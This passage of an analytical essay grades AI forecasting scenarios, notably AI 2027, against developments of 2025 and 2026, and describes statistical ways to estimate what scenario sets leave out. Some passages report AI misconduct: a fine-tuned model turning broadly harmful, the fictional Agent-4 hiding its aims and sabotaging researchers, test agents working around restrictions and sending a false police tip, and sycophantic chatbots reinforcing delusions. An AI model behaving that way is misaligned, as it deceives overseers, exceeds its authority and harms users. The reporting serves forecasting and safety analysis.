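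| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The students spread the rest over the branches they could see. For example, their estimate for the battery rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share and the students moved only 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were small, and only 13 mechanics saw the full tree. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though even they did not adjust completely.

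None of these figures measure how often batteries fail. People who saw the full tree may also have been wrong, so the experiment shows only that estimates depended on which branches the researchers included.

In a second study, people who saw a fault tree with some branches removed also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. A short list of AI risks might similarly make the total risk look smaller, although the study was only about cars.

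Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates. The first is availability. People may not think of the missing causes, so prompting them should help. The second is ambiguity. People may be unsure where a cause belongs and count an ignition fault as a battery problem, so clearer definitions should help. The third is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Readers could easily place the same trust in an official scenario set, so its writers should explain how they compiled the list.

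### How a description changes a probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If H is one possibility and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

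where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of its parts is called unpacking. According to the theory, this generally increases support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes them more prominent.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995) with 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

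With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50 per cent. With the long list, they gave a total of 69 per cent to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The probability they gave to gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 per cent.

Under the formula, if support for gastroenteritis is 31 units and support for all the alternatives is 69, the probability of gastroenteritis is 31 per cent. If support for gastroenteritis stays the same, support for the alternatives has to rise to about 163 units for the probability to fall to 16 per cent, since 31 / (31 + 163) ≈ 0.16. Mentioning three more diagnoses would therefore have more than doubled the support for the alternatives.

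The way a case is described can affect decisions as well as probability estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a case of fever and headache, and told them all that many diagnoses were possible. When the text named only sinusitis as an example, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent when it also named four more serious conditions.

A planner could therefore unpack a catch-all entry into, say, a new training method, a new way of selling AI, an unexpected political reaction and anything else. This is a good way to find omissions, and it would probably increase the total probability, but not necessarily to the right level. In another of the medical experiments, four groups of doctors each judged the probability of a different outcome for the same heart patient. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, but their average probabilities added up to 164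 per cent.

The choice of examples also affects how likely people judge an event to be. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old hated some types of pets. Across the questions, the average estimate for the general description was 56.2 per cent. Adding a typical example, such as tarantulas, barely changed the average (57.3 per cent), but adding an untypical one, such as horses, lowered it to 44.6 per cent, contrary to support theory.

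Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that the basic effect of unpacking is not robust. They note that it appeared in an earlier experiment about a trial, where unpacking may have reminded people that a jury can fail to reach a verdict. A scenario audit is meant to find such forgotten possibilities, so unpacking may work better there than it did with pets. But people could assign less probability to a catch-all illustrated with a bizarre example than to one with no example.

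### Whether anyone could have foreseen them

A rival explanation is that scenario writers made no mistake, because nobody can foresee an invention. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that we cannot predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods, because we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre gave an example in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will soon invent the wheel, and a listener asks what a wheel is. By describing the rim, spokes and hub, the forecaster has already invented it.

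This argument is strongest for in-context learning. Someone who predicted in 2015 that a network trained only to predict web text would learn new tasks from examples in its input would, by making that prediction, have outlined a research programme.

But people can describe an idea before they know whether it works. Anyone who can describe a wheel can try to carve one, whereas testing GPT-3 took a great deal of computing power and data. Aaronson thought of a chatbot trained on the internet's text years before anyone could show how well it would work. A scenario set can include an idea in the years between its description and its test.

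What an invention will do also matters more to planners than how it works. Turing could describe a conversing machine without knowing how to build one. A planner who imagined "a system that takes on a new job when a user describes it" would have known enough to ask how anyone could test it before release.

Many of the missed developments were decisions by companies and users rather than inventions. OpenAI put its chatbot on a free website, pupils used it for homework, and companies kept releasing stronger models. Predicting these events required some thought about how people would behave once a capable chatbot existed, but no new science, so the difficulty of predicting inventions does not justify leaving them out.

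Gloor accepts part of the argument. He thinks people sometimes have to wait for evidence about which way a trend will go, and that any detailed picture they draw before then will almost certainly be incomplete and partly wrong. He suggests they watch for early signs that events are departing from expectations. In 2018, a planner could have listed as one such sign a text model that performs tasks nobody trained it for. GPT-2 did this in February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT.

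## Testing the scenarios written since 2022

Anyone who wrote AI scenarios after ChatGPT came out knew that language models had become the leading approach to AI and that the public wanted chatbots. They could still miss later developments, and enough of 2025 and 2026 has passed to check whether they did.

### What the newer sets contain

The UK Government Office for Science built five scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts: "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI Wild West", "AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints". When the Office revised the set in 2026, it kept the same underlying factors but made job losses a separate factor. It also added a scenario that was missing from the 2023 set, "Augmented Growth", in which AI can do most remote work and is fairly safe, yet most people keep their jobs.

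*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, extrapolates from trends in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow about threefold a year, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. Aschenbrenner concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He expected that automated research would then speed up progress enormously, and that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a formal project to build general AI.

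*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each model to speed up work on the next. China steals one of the models, the US government increases its control over the company, and in September 2027 researchers find signs that a model called Agent-4 is working against them. The story then splits into one ending in which a committee votes to keep using Agent-4 and another in which development slows.

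The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month, April 2025. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect AI's "transformative economic and societal impacts" (quoted in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*) to take decades too, because organisations adapt much more slowly than new inventions appear.

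Other sets cover a similar range. The four scenarios that Hobbs and colleagues wrote for the OECD run from stalled to accelerated progress, and those in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* run from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

At least two of these scenario sets count as prevailing. UK departments use the Government Office for Science's scenarios to test policies, and US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

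### How the forecasts have held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, with what happened in 2025. It puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 / 0.65), so the acceleration would begin in late 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario places in December 2027, would arrive in mid-2029. AI Futures Project expects somewhat later dates than these because it thinks computing power and research staff will grow more slowly.

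The individual results varied a lot. In the story, AI scored 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best actual model reached 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The headline figure is an average across categories, chosen to keep the seven predictions about computing power from dominating. A plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75 per cent.

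The authors judged most of the story's qualitative descriptions to be on pace. One exception was the race between companies. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors put the real gap between the top US companies at two months or less. They were grading their own work, but they printed the original text beside each verdict, so readers can easily check the grades. They could calculate a pace only for things that were in the story, which is a larger problem for an audit of omissions.

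*Situational Awareness* has a good record on investment, which has run ahead of Aschenbrenner's projections. Computing power and AI's skill at office work have also grown roughly as he expected. In mid-2026 it was too early to grade four of his eight main predictions, including automated research and the government project.

Aschenbrenner was most clearly wrong about open models, whose weights anyone can download. He expected them to fade as the leading companies guarded their algorithms, which would give the United States a lasting advantage. Instead, Chinese companies have kept publishing strong open models. In its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science estimates that open models match closed ones after about three months. Aschenbrenner's defenders can point out that the very best models are still closed, but his case for treating weights as state secrets depended on a lasting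 lead. Secrecy delays a rival by only a few months if the rival can then download an equivalent model.

*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to grade because its main claim is about decades. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than one would expect from a slow technology. But only about one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms less than a third of employees did. In November 2025, authors from both sides published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI might soon pass most existing benchmarks and still regularly fail at mundane tasks.

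The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work and expecting fast progress, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their answers with what happened, showing which kinds of forecast went wrong.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is expert level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
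| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmarks well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave respondents a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The companies' actual starting revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

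One of the survey's questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. It was never answered, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. The forecasters had considered how persuasive the models might become, but the question also depended on OpenAI continuing to rate that risk.

In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made for the year, in a post on Planned Obsolescence. She had given five tasks an 80 per cent chance and five harder ones a 20 per cent chance, so about five should have come true by the end of December. By mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably also make a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt. In her view, AI had beaten her prediction about publishable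 mathematics "in spirit", though it may not have written a paper unaided. But no AI had organised a wedding, and she was unsure whether one could manage a child's birthday party.

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. The order is at least as interesting as the speed, because AI managed the mathematics before the party, which most people would find much easier.

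Observers disagree about whether forecasters as a whole have been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she checked had overestimated AI. She notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI, which probably explains much of the difference.

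One forecaster in her collection gave a 60 per cent chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. That did not happen, but Anthropic's AI, Claude, solved one in November 2026.

The strongest evidence that *AI 2027* forecast progress too fast comes from OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own research work. Naam (2026) compares these data with the scenario's projections in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 per cent reliability, the tasks the scenario projected AI could do are more than 100 times longer than those AI managed at the companies. The two are not directly comparable, because the projection came from tidy software tests and the company data from messier work. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up the kind of research work the companies measured.

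### Choosing ten developments

To look for omissions, this section starts from the ten developments below, which happened between the publication of *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 and early December 2026. Each was a technical landmark, or led a government, a court or a leading laboratory to change what it was doing. Five concern what AI systems can do or how they behave, and five concern decisions by companies and officials, or effects on users. The groups are equal in size so that the mix of events does not skew the test of whether misses fall mainly in politics.

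This rule still leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement, so the tally is a better guide to the kinds of developments the scenarios left out than to how complete the scenarios were.

The cut-off date excludes one well-known surprise, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, with the real one hidden among them, and they rated the real one highly surprising. Hindsight could not have affected these ratings, so they are unusually good evidence that the result was unanticipated. But the paper came out about five weeks before *AI 2027*, so the result can be used to test only older scenario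 sets.

The table grades *AI 2027*, which describes particular events in much more detail than the essays by Aschenbrenner or by Narayanan and Kapoor. The third column lists details that would have changed a plan.

| Broad description | Grade | Details | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does much of the programming at leading laboratories | Anticipated | AI writes most of the code by late 2026, and people steer it | Anticipated |
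| AI can help people to make biological weapons | Anticipated | In 2025 companies judge that their new models may help beginners, and tighten their safeguards | Anticipated |
| AI outperforms experts in a hard field outside AI research | Present with the wrong date | AI proves famous conjectures before it can do AI research without people | Present in the wrong form or order |
| AI finds new ways to attack security systems | Anticipated | AI makes discoveries about the mathematics of encryption, and governments reassess their standards | Absent |
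| AI does things that its developers did not authorise | Anticipated | Agents under test get round restrictions and act on real outside websites, with little harm | Present in the wrong form or order |
| Companies keep their strongest models for internal use | Anticipated | The public models lag well behind, partly for safety reasons | Anticipated |
| A leading laboratory slows its own work for safety | Present with the wrong date | Laboratories delay or shelve models by their own decision, with no proof that a model is plotting | Present in the wrong form or order |
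| The US government gains power over how companies use and share their models | Anticipated | It uses export law to make a company withdraw models already on sale | Present in the wrong form or order |
| The US government and a leading laboratory clash over military AI | Present in the wrong form or order | The Pentagon blacklists a laboratory that wants limits on weapons and surveillance | Absent |
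| People form attachments to chatbots that harm some of them | Mentioned in passing | Chatbots reinforce some users' delusions, and a company changes its models in response | Absent |

### What *AI 2027* got right

The story's biggest success is probably its forecast that a company would keep its strongest models for internal use. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, citing its dangers, and uses it for research. In July 2027 the public gets only a cheaper, weaker version of the next model, Agent-3. In February 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project's grading objected that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the laboratories had them. The objection seemed reasonable at the time, but by November Axios was reporting in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models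 far more powerful than their public ones.

AI 2027 also describes a legal consequence of keeping models inside the company. The fictional company OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before "deployment", but defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute never sees the models that matter most. A regulator that read this in 2025 could have checked its own agreements for the same gap.

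In the story, a model of late 2025 could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons. During 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic moved new models into a higher category of biological risk. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey had put the chance of OpenAI doing this at only 30 per cent.

The story also describes programming well. In its version of late 2026, the most sought-after software workers are people who can manage teams of AIs. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Google DeepMind said AI wrote most of its production code, while people steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of changes.

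### Where the details went wrong

In *AI 2027*, AI masters AI research first, and superhuman ability in everything else follows within months. In mathematics, a major advance came before AI had mastered AI research. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The next day the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof still involved a person, but nothing comparable happens in the scenario until well into 2027.

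People who did not write the scenarios had predicted this more clearly. Taylor lists a bet from 2025 that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for a top journal. Another forecaster expected AI to dominate pure mathematics by about 2030 without affecting technology much, because most pure mathematics has no practical use.

Ten days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic published results suggesting that such work can have practical uses. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards, but they expect it to improve. The AIs in *AI 2027* do a lot of hacking, but they look for weaknesses in computers and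 software. A planner using that scenario would have prepared to patch programs faster, which does not help if the weakness is in the mathematics. Fixing that means replacing the encryption method everywhere, which takes years.

The story's rogue AI, Agent-4, hides its aims and does not try to escape, because it expects to gain more by appearing loyal. The real incidents of 2026 were clumsier. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually because it worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one case a model sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. A company expecting Agent-4 would have invested in detecting hidden plans, but it also needed to control the internet connection during tests.

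In *AI 2027*, a laboratory considers stopping only after researchers have gathered evidence that the AI model Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. A joint committee of company and government then makes the decision. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

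These pauses were small, and arguably fit the story's race ending better than its slowdown ending. Warnings like *AI 2027* may have encouraged them, in which case the story became less accurate because people took it seriously. Its authors want a slowdown, and in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported.

Export controls appear often in *AI 2027* as a way to keep chips from China. The government gains power over OpenBrain through contracts, security clearances and a seat in its management, and it lets the company sell a model that outside testers consider extremely dangerous. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how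 this and later steps came to work like a licensing system.

A more generous coder could raise this grade by counting a companion essay, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which one of the scenario's co-authors published on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that once AI mastered hacking, governments would come under intense pressure to step in. He thought they would treat AI companies like uranium miners or fertiliser factories rather than fully nationalise them. This comes close to what happened, because export law is one of the main ways governments control dangerous goods.

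The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has no real counterpart in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the Defense Department starts to expand its contracts with the leading company, OpenBrain, in late 2026, and the company works hard to stay on good terms with the government. In reality, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The scenario gets the middle grade for the broad description because its White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. But that quarrel is over whether the company has lost control of its AI, so a planner would not have learned from it that a laboratory might refuse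 military work.

AI 2027 is weakest on chatbots that feed delusions. In its story, one in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend by July 2027, and the models flatter their users, but the flattery matters to the plot mainly because it hides the models' faults from researchers. AI 2027 also expected no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of the previous two years, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 may be a counterexample.

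OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure shows how many vulnerable people were talking to the chatbot rather than how much harm it did. OpenAI retrained its model to respond to them more carefully.

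### The tally

| Grade | Broad descriptions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | 6 | 3 |
| Present with the wrong date | 2 | 0 |
| Present in the wrong form or order | 1 | 4 |
| Mentioned in passing | 1 | 0 |
| Absent | 0 | 3 |

*AI 2027* missed two of the ten broad descriptions and seven of the ten detailed ones, if wrong forms, passing mentions and absences all count as misses. The broad result is very good for a single story written up to 20 months beforehand. It is much better than the result for the 2016 documents, though those forecasts were made further in advance.

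The UK's 2026 set came out on 15 June 2026, so only four of the developments clearly came later: the mathematical proofs, the encryption results, the test agents and the laboratories' delays. The set does better than *AI 2027* on mathematics. In its "Augmented Growth" scenario, AI far outperforms mathematicians but has not taken over all of AI research, so the set anticipated both. But in its two slowest scenarios, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, which already looks too pessimistic for mathematics.

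The UK set has the same grades as *AI 2027* on encryption and test agents. It covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and agents that surprise their operators, but not new attacks on encryption methods or accidents during a developer's own tests. It does not cover the delays at either level. AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios because of shortages of computing power and data, the limits of current designs, and international conflict, but no company decides to wait in either.

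### Whether the misses are now political

Both of the broad misses in *AI 2027* are in the half of the list about institutions and users. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because two misses placed at random among the ten developments would both land in that half about 22 per cent of the time (5/10 × 4/9). At the detailed level the difference almost disappears, with three technical misses and four institutional ones. Counting the essay about uranium miners would remove one institutional miss, leaving three of each.

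The forecasters in the AI Digest survey were much better at predicting benchmark scores than revenue or public opinion. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because they had less good data on AI's effects to extrapolate from. Benchmark scores usually follow a curve, but forecasters had no similar trend from which to predict how the Pentagon would react to a supplier that set conditions.

Scenarios still miss technical developments. Researchers did not expect narrow training to make a model broadly harmful, and the scenario writers did not foresee discoveries about encryption. *AI 2027* also had an advantage in forecasting technique that authors in 2016 lacked, because the leading method did not change between its writing and the events. If another method overtakes language models, technical misses could easily become more common again.

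The political misses may be easier to reduce. Nobody could have predicted in 2025 which official would quarrel with which company, but the government already had the power to restrict exports and exclude risky suppliers. A scenario writer could have listed the existing legal powers that might stop a model or punish its maker, and asked what would happen if an official used each one. *AI 2027* does this for the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. Forecasters at FutureSearch who studied the story's models in 2025 also named government intervention as one reason to expect slower progress, so the possibility that the state would be an obstacle was already known.

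The UK set has a different difficulty, because its scenarios deliberately leave out anything the UK government might do. This is sensible, since officials want to test their own policies against a neutral background. But the Government Office for Science also says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it leads to government intervention, which the scenarios exclude. A department that wants to know how a sudden ban or a forced withdrawal would affect its services has to write that scenario itself.

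## Estimating how much a scenario set leaves out

A department that adds a scenario of its own still won't know how many others are missing. The most direct way to estimate that number is to count what similar sets missed in the past. Two other methods, from ecology and code-breaking, need no record of past events, but they don't measure quite what a planner wants to know.

### Counting past misses

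A back-test applies a method to a period whose outcome the auditor already knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor picks 20 important developments by a neutral rule and finds that 6 were absent from a scenario set of the time. The natural estimate is that a similar set today leaves out 30 per cent. Twenty is a small sample, so the true rate could be well above or below that. A standard formula, Wilson's, gives the likely range:

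(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share missed, n is the number of developments, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If a scenario set missed 6 of 20 developments, the interval is about 15 to 52 per cent.

The grades for *AI 2027* on ten developments of 2025 and 2026 can go into the same formula.

| What counts as a miss | Misses out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
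| Broad description absent, mentioned in passing or in the wrong form | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| Detailed description absent | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| Detailed description absent, mentioned in passing or in the wrong form | 7 | 40% to 89% |

The estimate ranges from 20 to 70 per cent depending on the definition, so a planner can learn very little from an auditor's figure without knowing which definition it uses.

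These intervals are also too narrow, because the formula treats the developments as independent. The mathematical proofs and the encryption results both came from AI getting better at mathematics, and the same US administration was responsible for both the forced withdrawal of models and the Pentagon's blacklisting. If the ten developments count as only five independent ones, the broad result becomes one miss in five, with an interval of 4 to 62 per cent.

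Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side of 30 per cent would take roughly 80 independent developments. Few periods contain that many important ones, and adding minor ones changes what is being estimated.

The older episodes can't show how much a scenario set leaves out. When eight planning documents from 2013 to 2019 were graded on language models, in-context learning and chatbots, six of the eight broad grades and all eight detailed grades were misses. But people study these three developments because they were surprises, so the high miss rate mostly reflects how the developments were chosen.

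### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and fishing again. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a 2023 survey of ways to judge what a database leaves out, gives an example with seven marked fish. If 40 per cent of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 40 per cent of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds roughly 17 fish.

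Suppose, again with invented figures, that two teams working separately list developments that could matter by 2030. One team lists 30, the other lists 24, and 12 are on both lists. The first team's list contains half of the second team's entries. If it also contains half of all the developments worth listing, the total is 60. The two lists cover 42 of them, so 18 are on neither.

Most of those 18 will never happen, so the result is not a count of coming surprises. It is also imprecise. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used two patient databases in this way, gives a version of the formula adjusted for small samples:

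N = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) / (N₁₂ + 1) − 1

N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the lists, and N₁₂ is the overlap. For the two teams, this gives an estimated total of 58.6 developments, with a 95 per cent interval of about 42 to 75. The number of developments on neither list could therefore be from 0 to 33, even if the method's assumptions hold.

One of those assumptions is that the lists are independent. They rarely are, because people who write about AI read the same papers and go to the same workshops. Developments that are easy to think of tend to appear on both lists, and difficult ones on neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low.

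A formula from Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, shows how much this matters. For two lists it amounts to:

missing = OR × (only on the first × only on the second) / on both

The odds ratio, OR, is the odds that a development on the first list is also on the second, divided by the odds that a development not on the first list is on the second. If the lists are independent, OR is 1 and the formula gives 18 × 12 / 12 = 18, as before.

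| Odds ratio | On neither list | Total | Share on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 60 | 30% |
| 2 | 36 | 78 | 46% |
| 3 | 54 | 96 | 56% |
| 5 | 90 | 132 | 68% |

Every row fits the same two lists equally well. Suppose both teams assumed that companies release whatever they build, and 40 further developments involve a company holding something back. Neither team would have listed any of the 40, so the lists would be the same, but the total missing would be 58, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.2.

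*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that two lists alone cannot show whether they are independent. Epidemiologists therefore recommend at least three sources, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*. A third team would help if it thought differently from the other two. If all three shared the assumption about releases, the third list would make the estimate look more reliable without improving it.

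Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) take the strictest view in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They argue that any such estimate needs an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, that no data can test this assumption, and that researchers who can't justify one for their own case should publish no estimate. Sun and colleagues instead let researchers set limits on the dependence and report the resulting range. For example, an auditor who thought the odds ratio was between 1 and 5 would report 18 to 90 missing developments.

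The permissive view seems more useful for scenario sets because the direction of the error is usually clear, so an auditor can present the 18 as a rough minimum. The exception is when one team has read the other's list and deliberately avoids repeating it, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Software engineers have tested the capture-recapture method by having several inspectors look for defects in the same document, where the set of defects stays fixed during the inspection. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that the estimates tended to be too low, and were lowest with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with so few inspectors.

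### Counting what only one document mentions

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a related problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. They wanted to estimate the probability that the next item sampled would be of a kind they had not seen before. Their solution, now called the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

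The reasoning is short. Suppose a sample contains n mentions of possible developments, drawn independently, and each mention has probability pᵢ of being about development i. The chance that development i comes up exactly once is n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all developments gives the expected number of single mentions, and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that a particular development is missing from the first n − 1 mentions and appears in the nth. The sum is therefore the chance that the nth mention is about something not yet on the list.

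In another invented example, ten scenario documents contain 200 mentions of 80 different developments, 30 of which appear only once. The chance that the next mention is of a development not already in the set is about 30/200, or 15 per cent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) derives limits on the error of such estimates. For 200 independent mentions, the typical error is at most about 5.6 percentage points.

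An extension by Good and George Toulmin predicts how many new developments a larger sample would add. If the extra mentions are t times as many as the original ones, the prediction is f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …, where f₁ is the number of developments mentioned once, f₂ the number mentioned twice, and so on. If f₁ is 30, f₂ is 16 and f₃ is 10, an eleventh document that adds 20 mentions to the original 200 makes t equal to 0.1, and the formula predicts about 2.9 new developments. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that the formula can become unstable once t is above 1. If t is 3, the first three terms are 90, −144 and 270, so the result depends on the last terms in the sum.

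So an auditor can use the method to estimate how much the next document would probably add, but not how much real events will add, because the sample consists of things people wrote. If ten authors all copy one famous scenario, few developments appear only once, and the estimate falls towards zero even though the set covers the future no better than before.

Engineers who test self-driving cars can better estimate how much their scenario sets leave out, because they can sample real traffic. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses recordings of that traffic. In a simplified version of its calculation, a type of situation that makes up 1 per cent of traffic has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in about 300 recordings. Forecasters can't collect a comparable sample of the next five years, because those years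 will happen only once.

The estimate is still useful for deciding whom to ask. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) calculates it separately for each of several experts, to choose the one most likely to produce something new on the next request. An organisation could do the same with groups of scenario writers. If machine-learning researchers keep repeating each other and former trade officials do not, the next invitation should probably go to a former trade official.

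A single prolific author can distort the estimate by listing dozens of unusual developments that nobody else mentions. The survey on databases suggests capping each contributor's new entries at two standard deviations above the average. It also reports a test on Wikidata, a public database that volunteers compile, in which estimators of this kind converged on the correct total for five of eight categories. That is a respectable result, but the researchers could look up the correct totals for those categories, and no such total is available for a scenario set.

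### Problems that affect all three methods

Developments have no natural unit, so in the example with two teams, someone had to decide which entries on the two lists were the same. A strict reader might match only 8 pairs, which gives an estimated total of 90 developments, with 44 on neither list. A lenient reader might match 16, which gives an estimate of 45, with 7 on neither list. Having a second person match the entries would show how much the estimate can vary, but there is no single correct way to match them.

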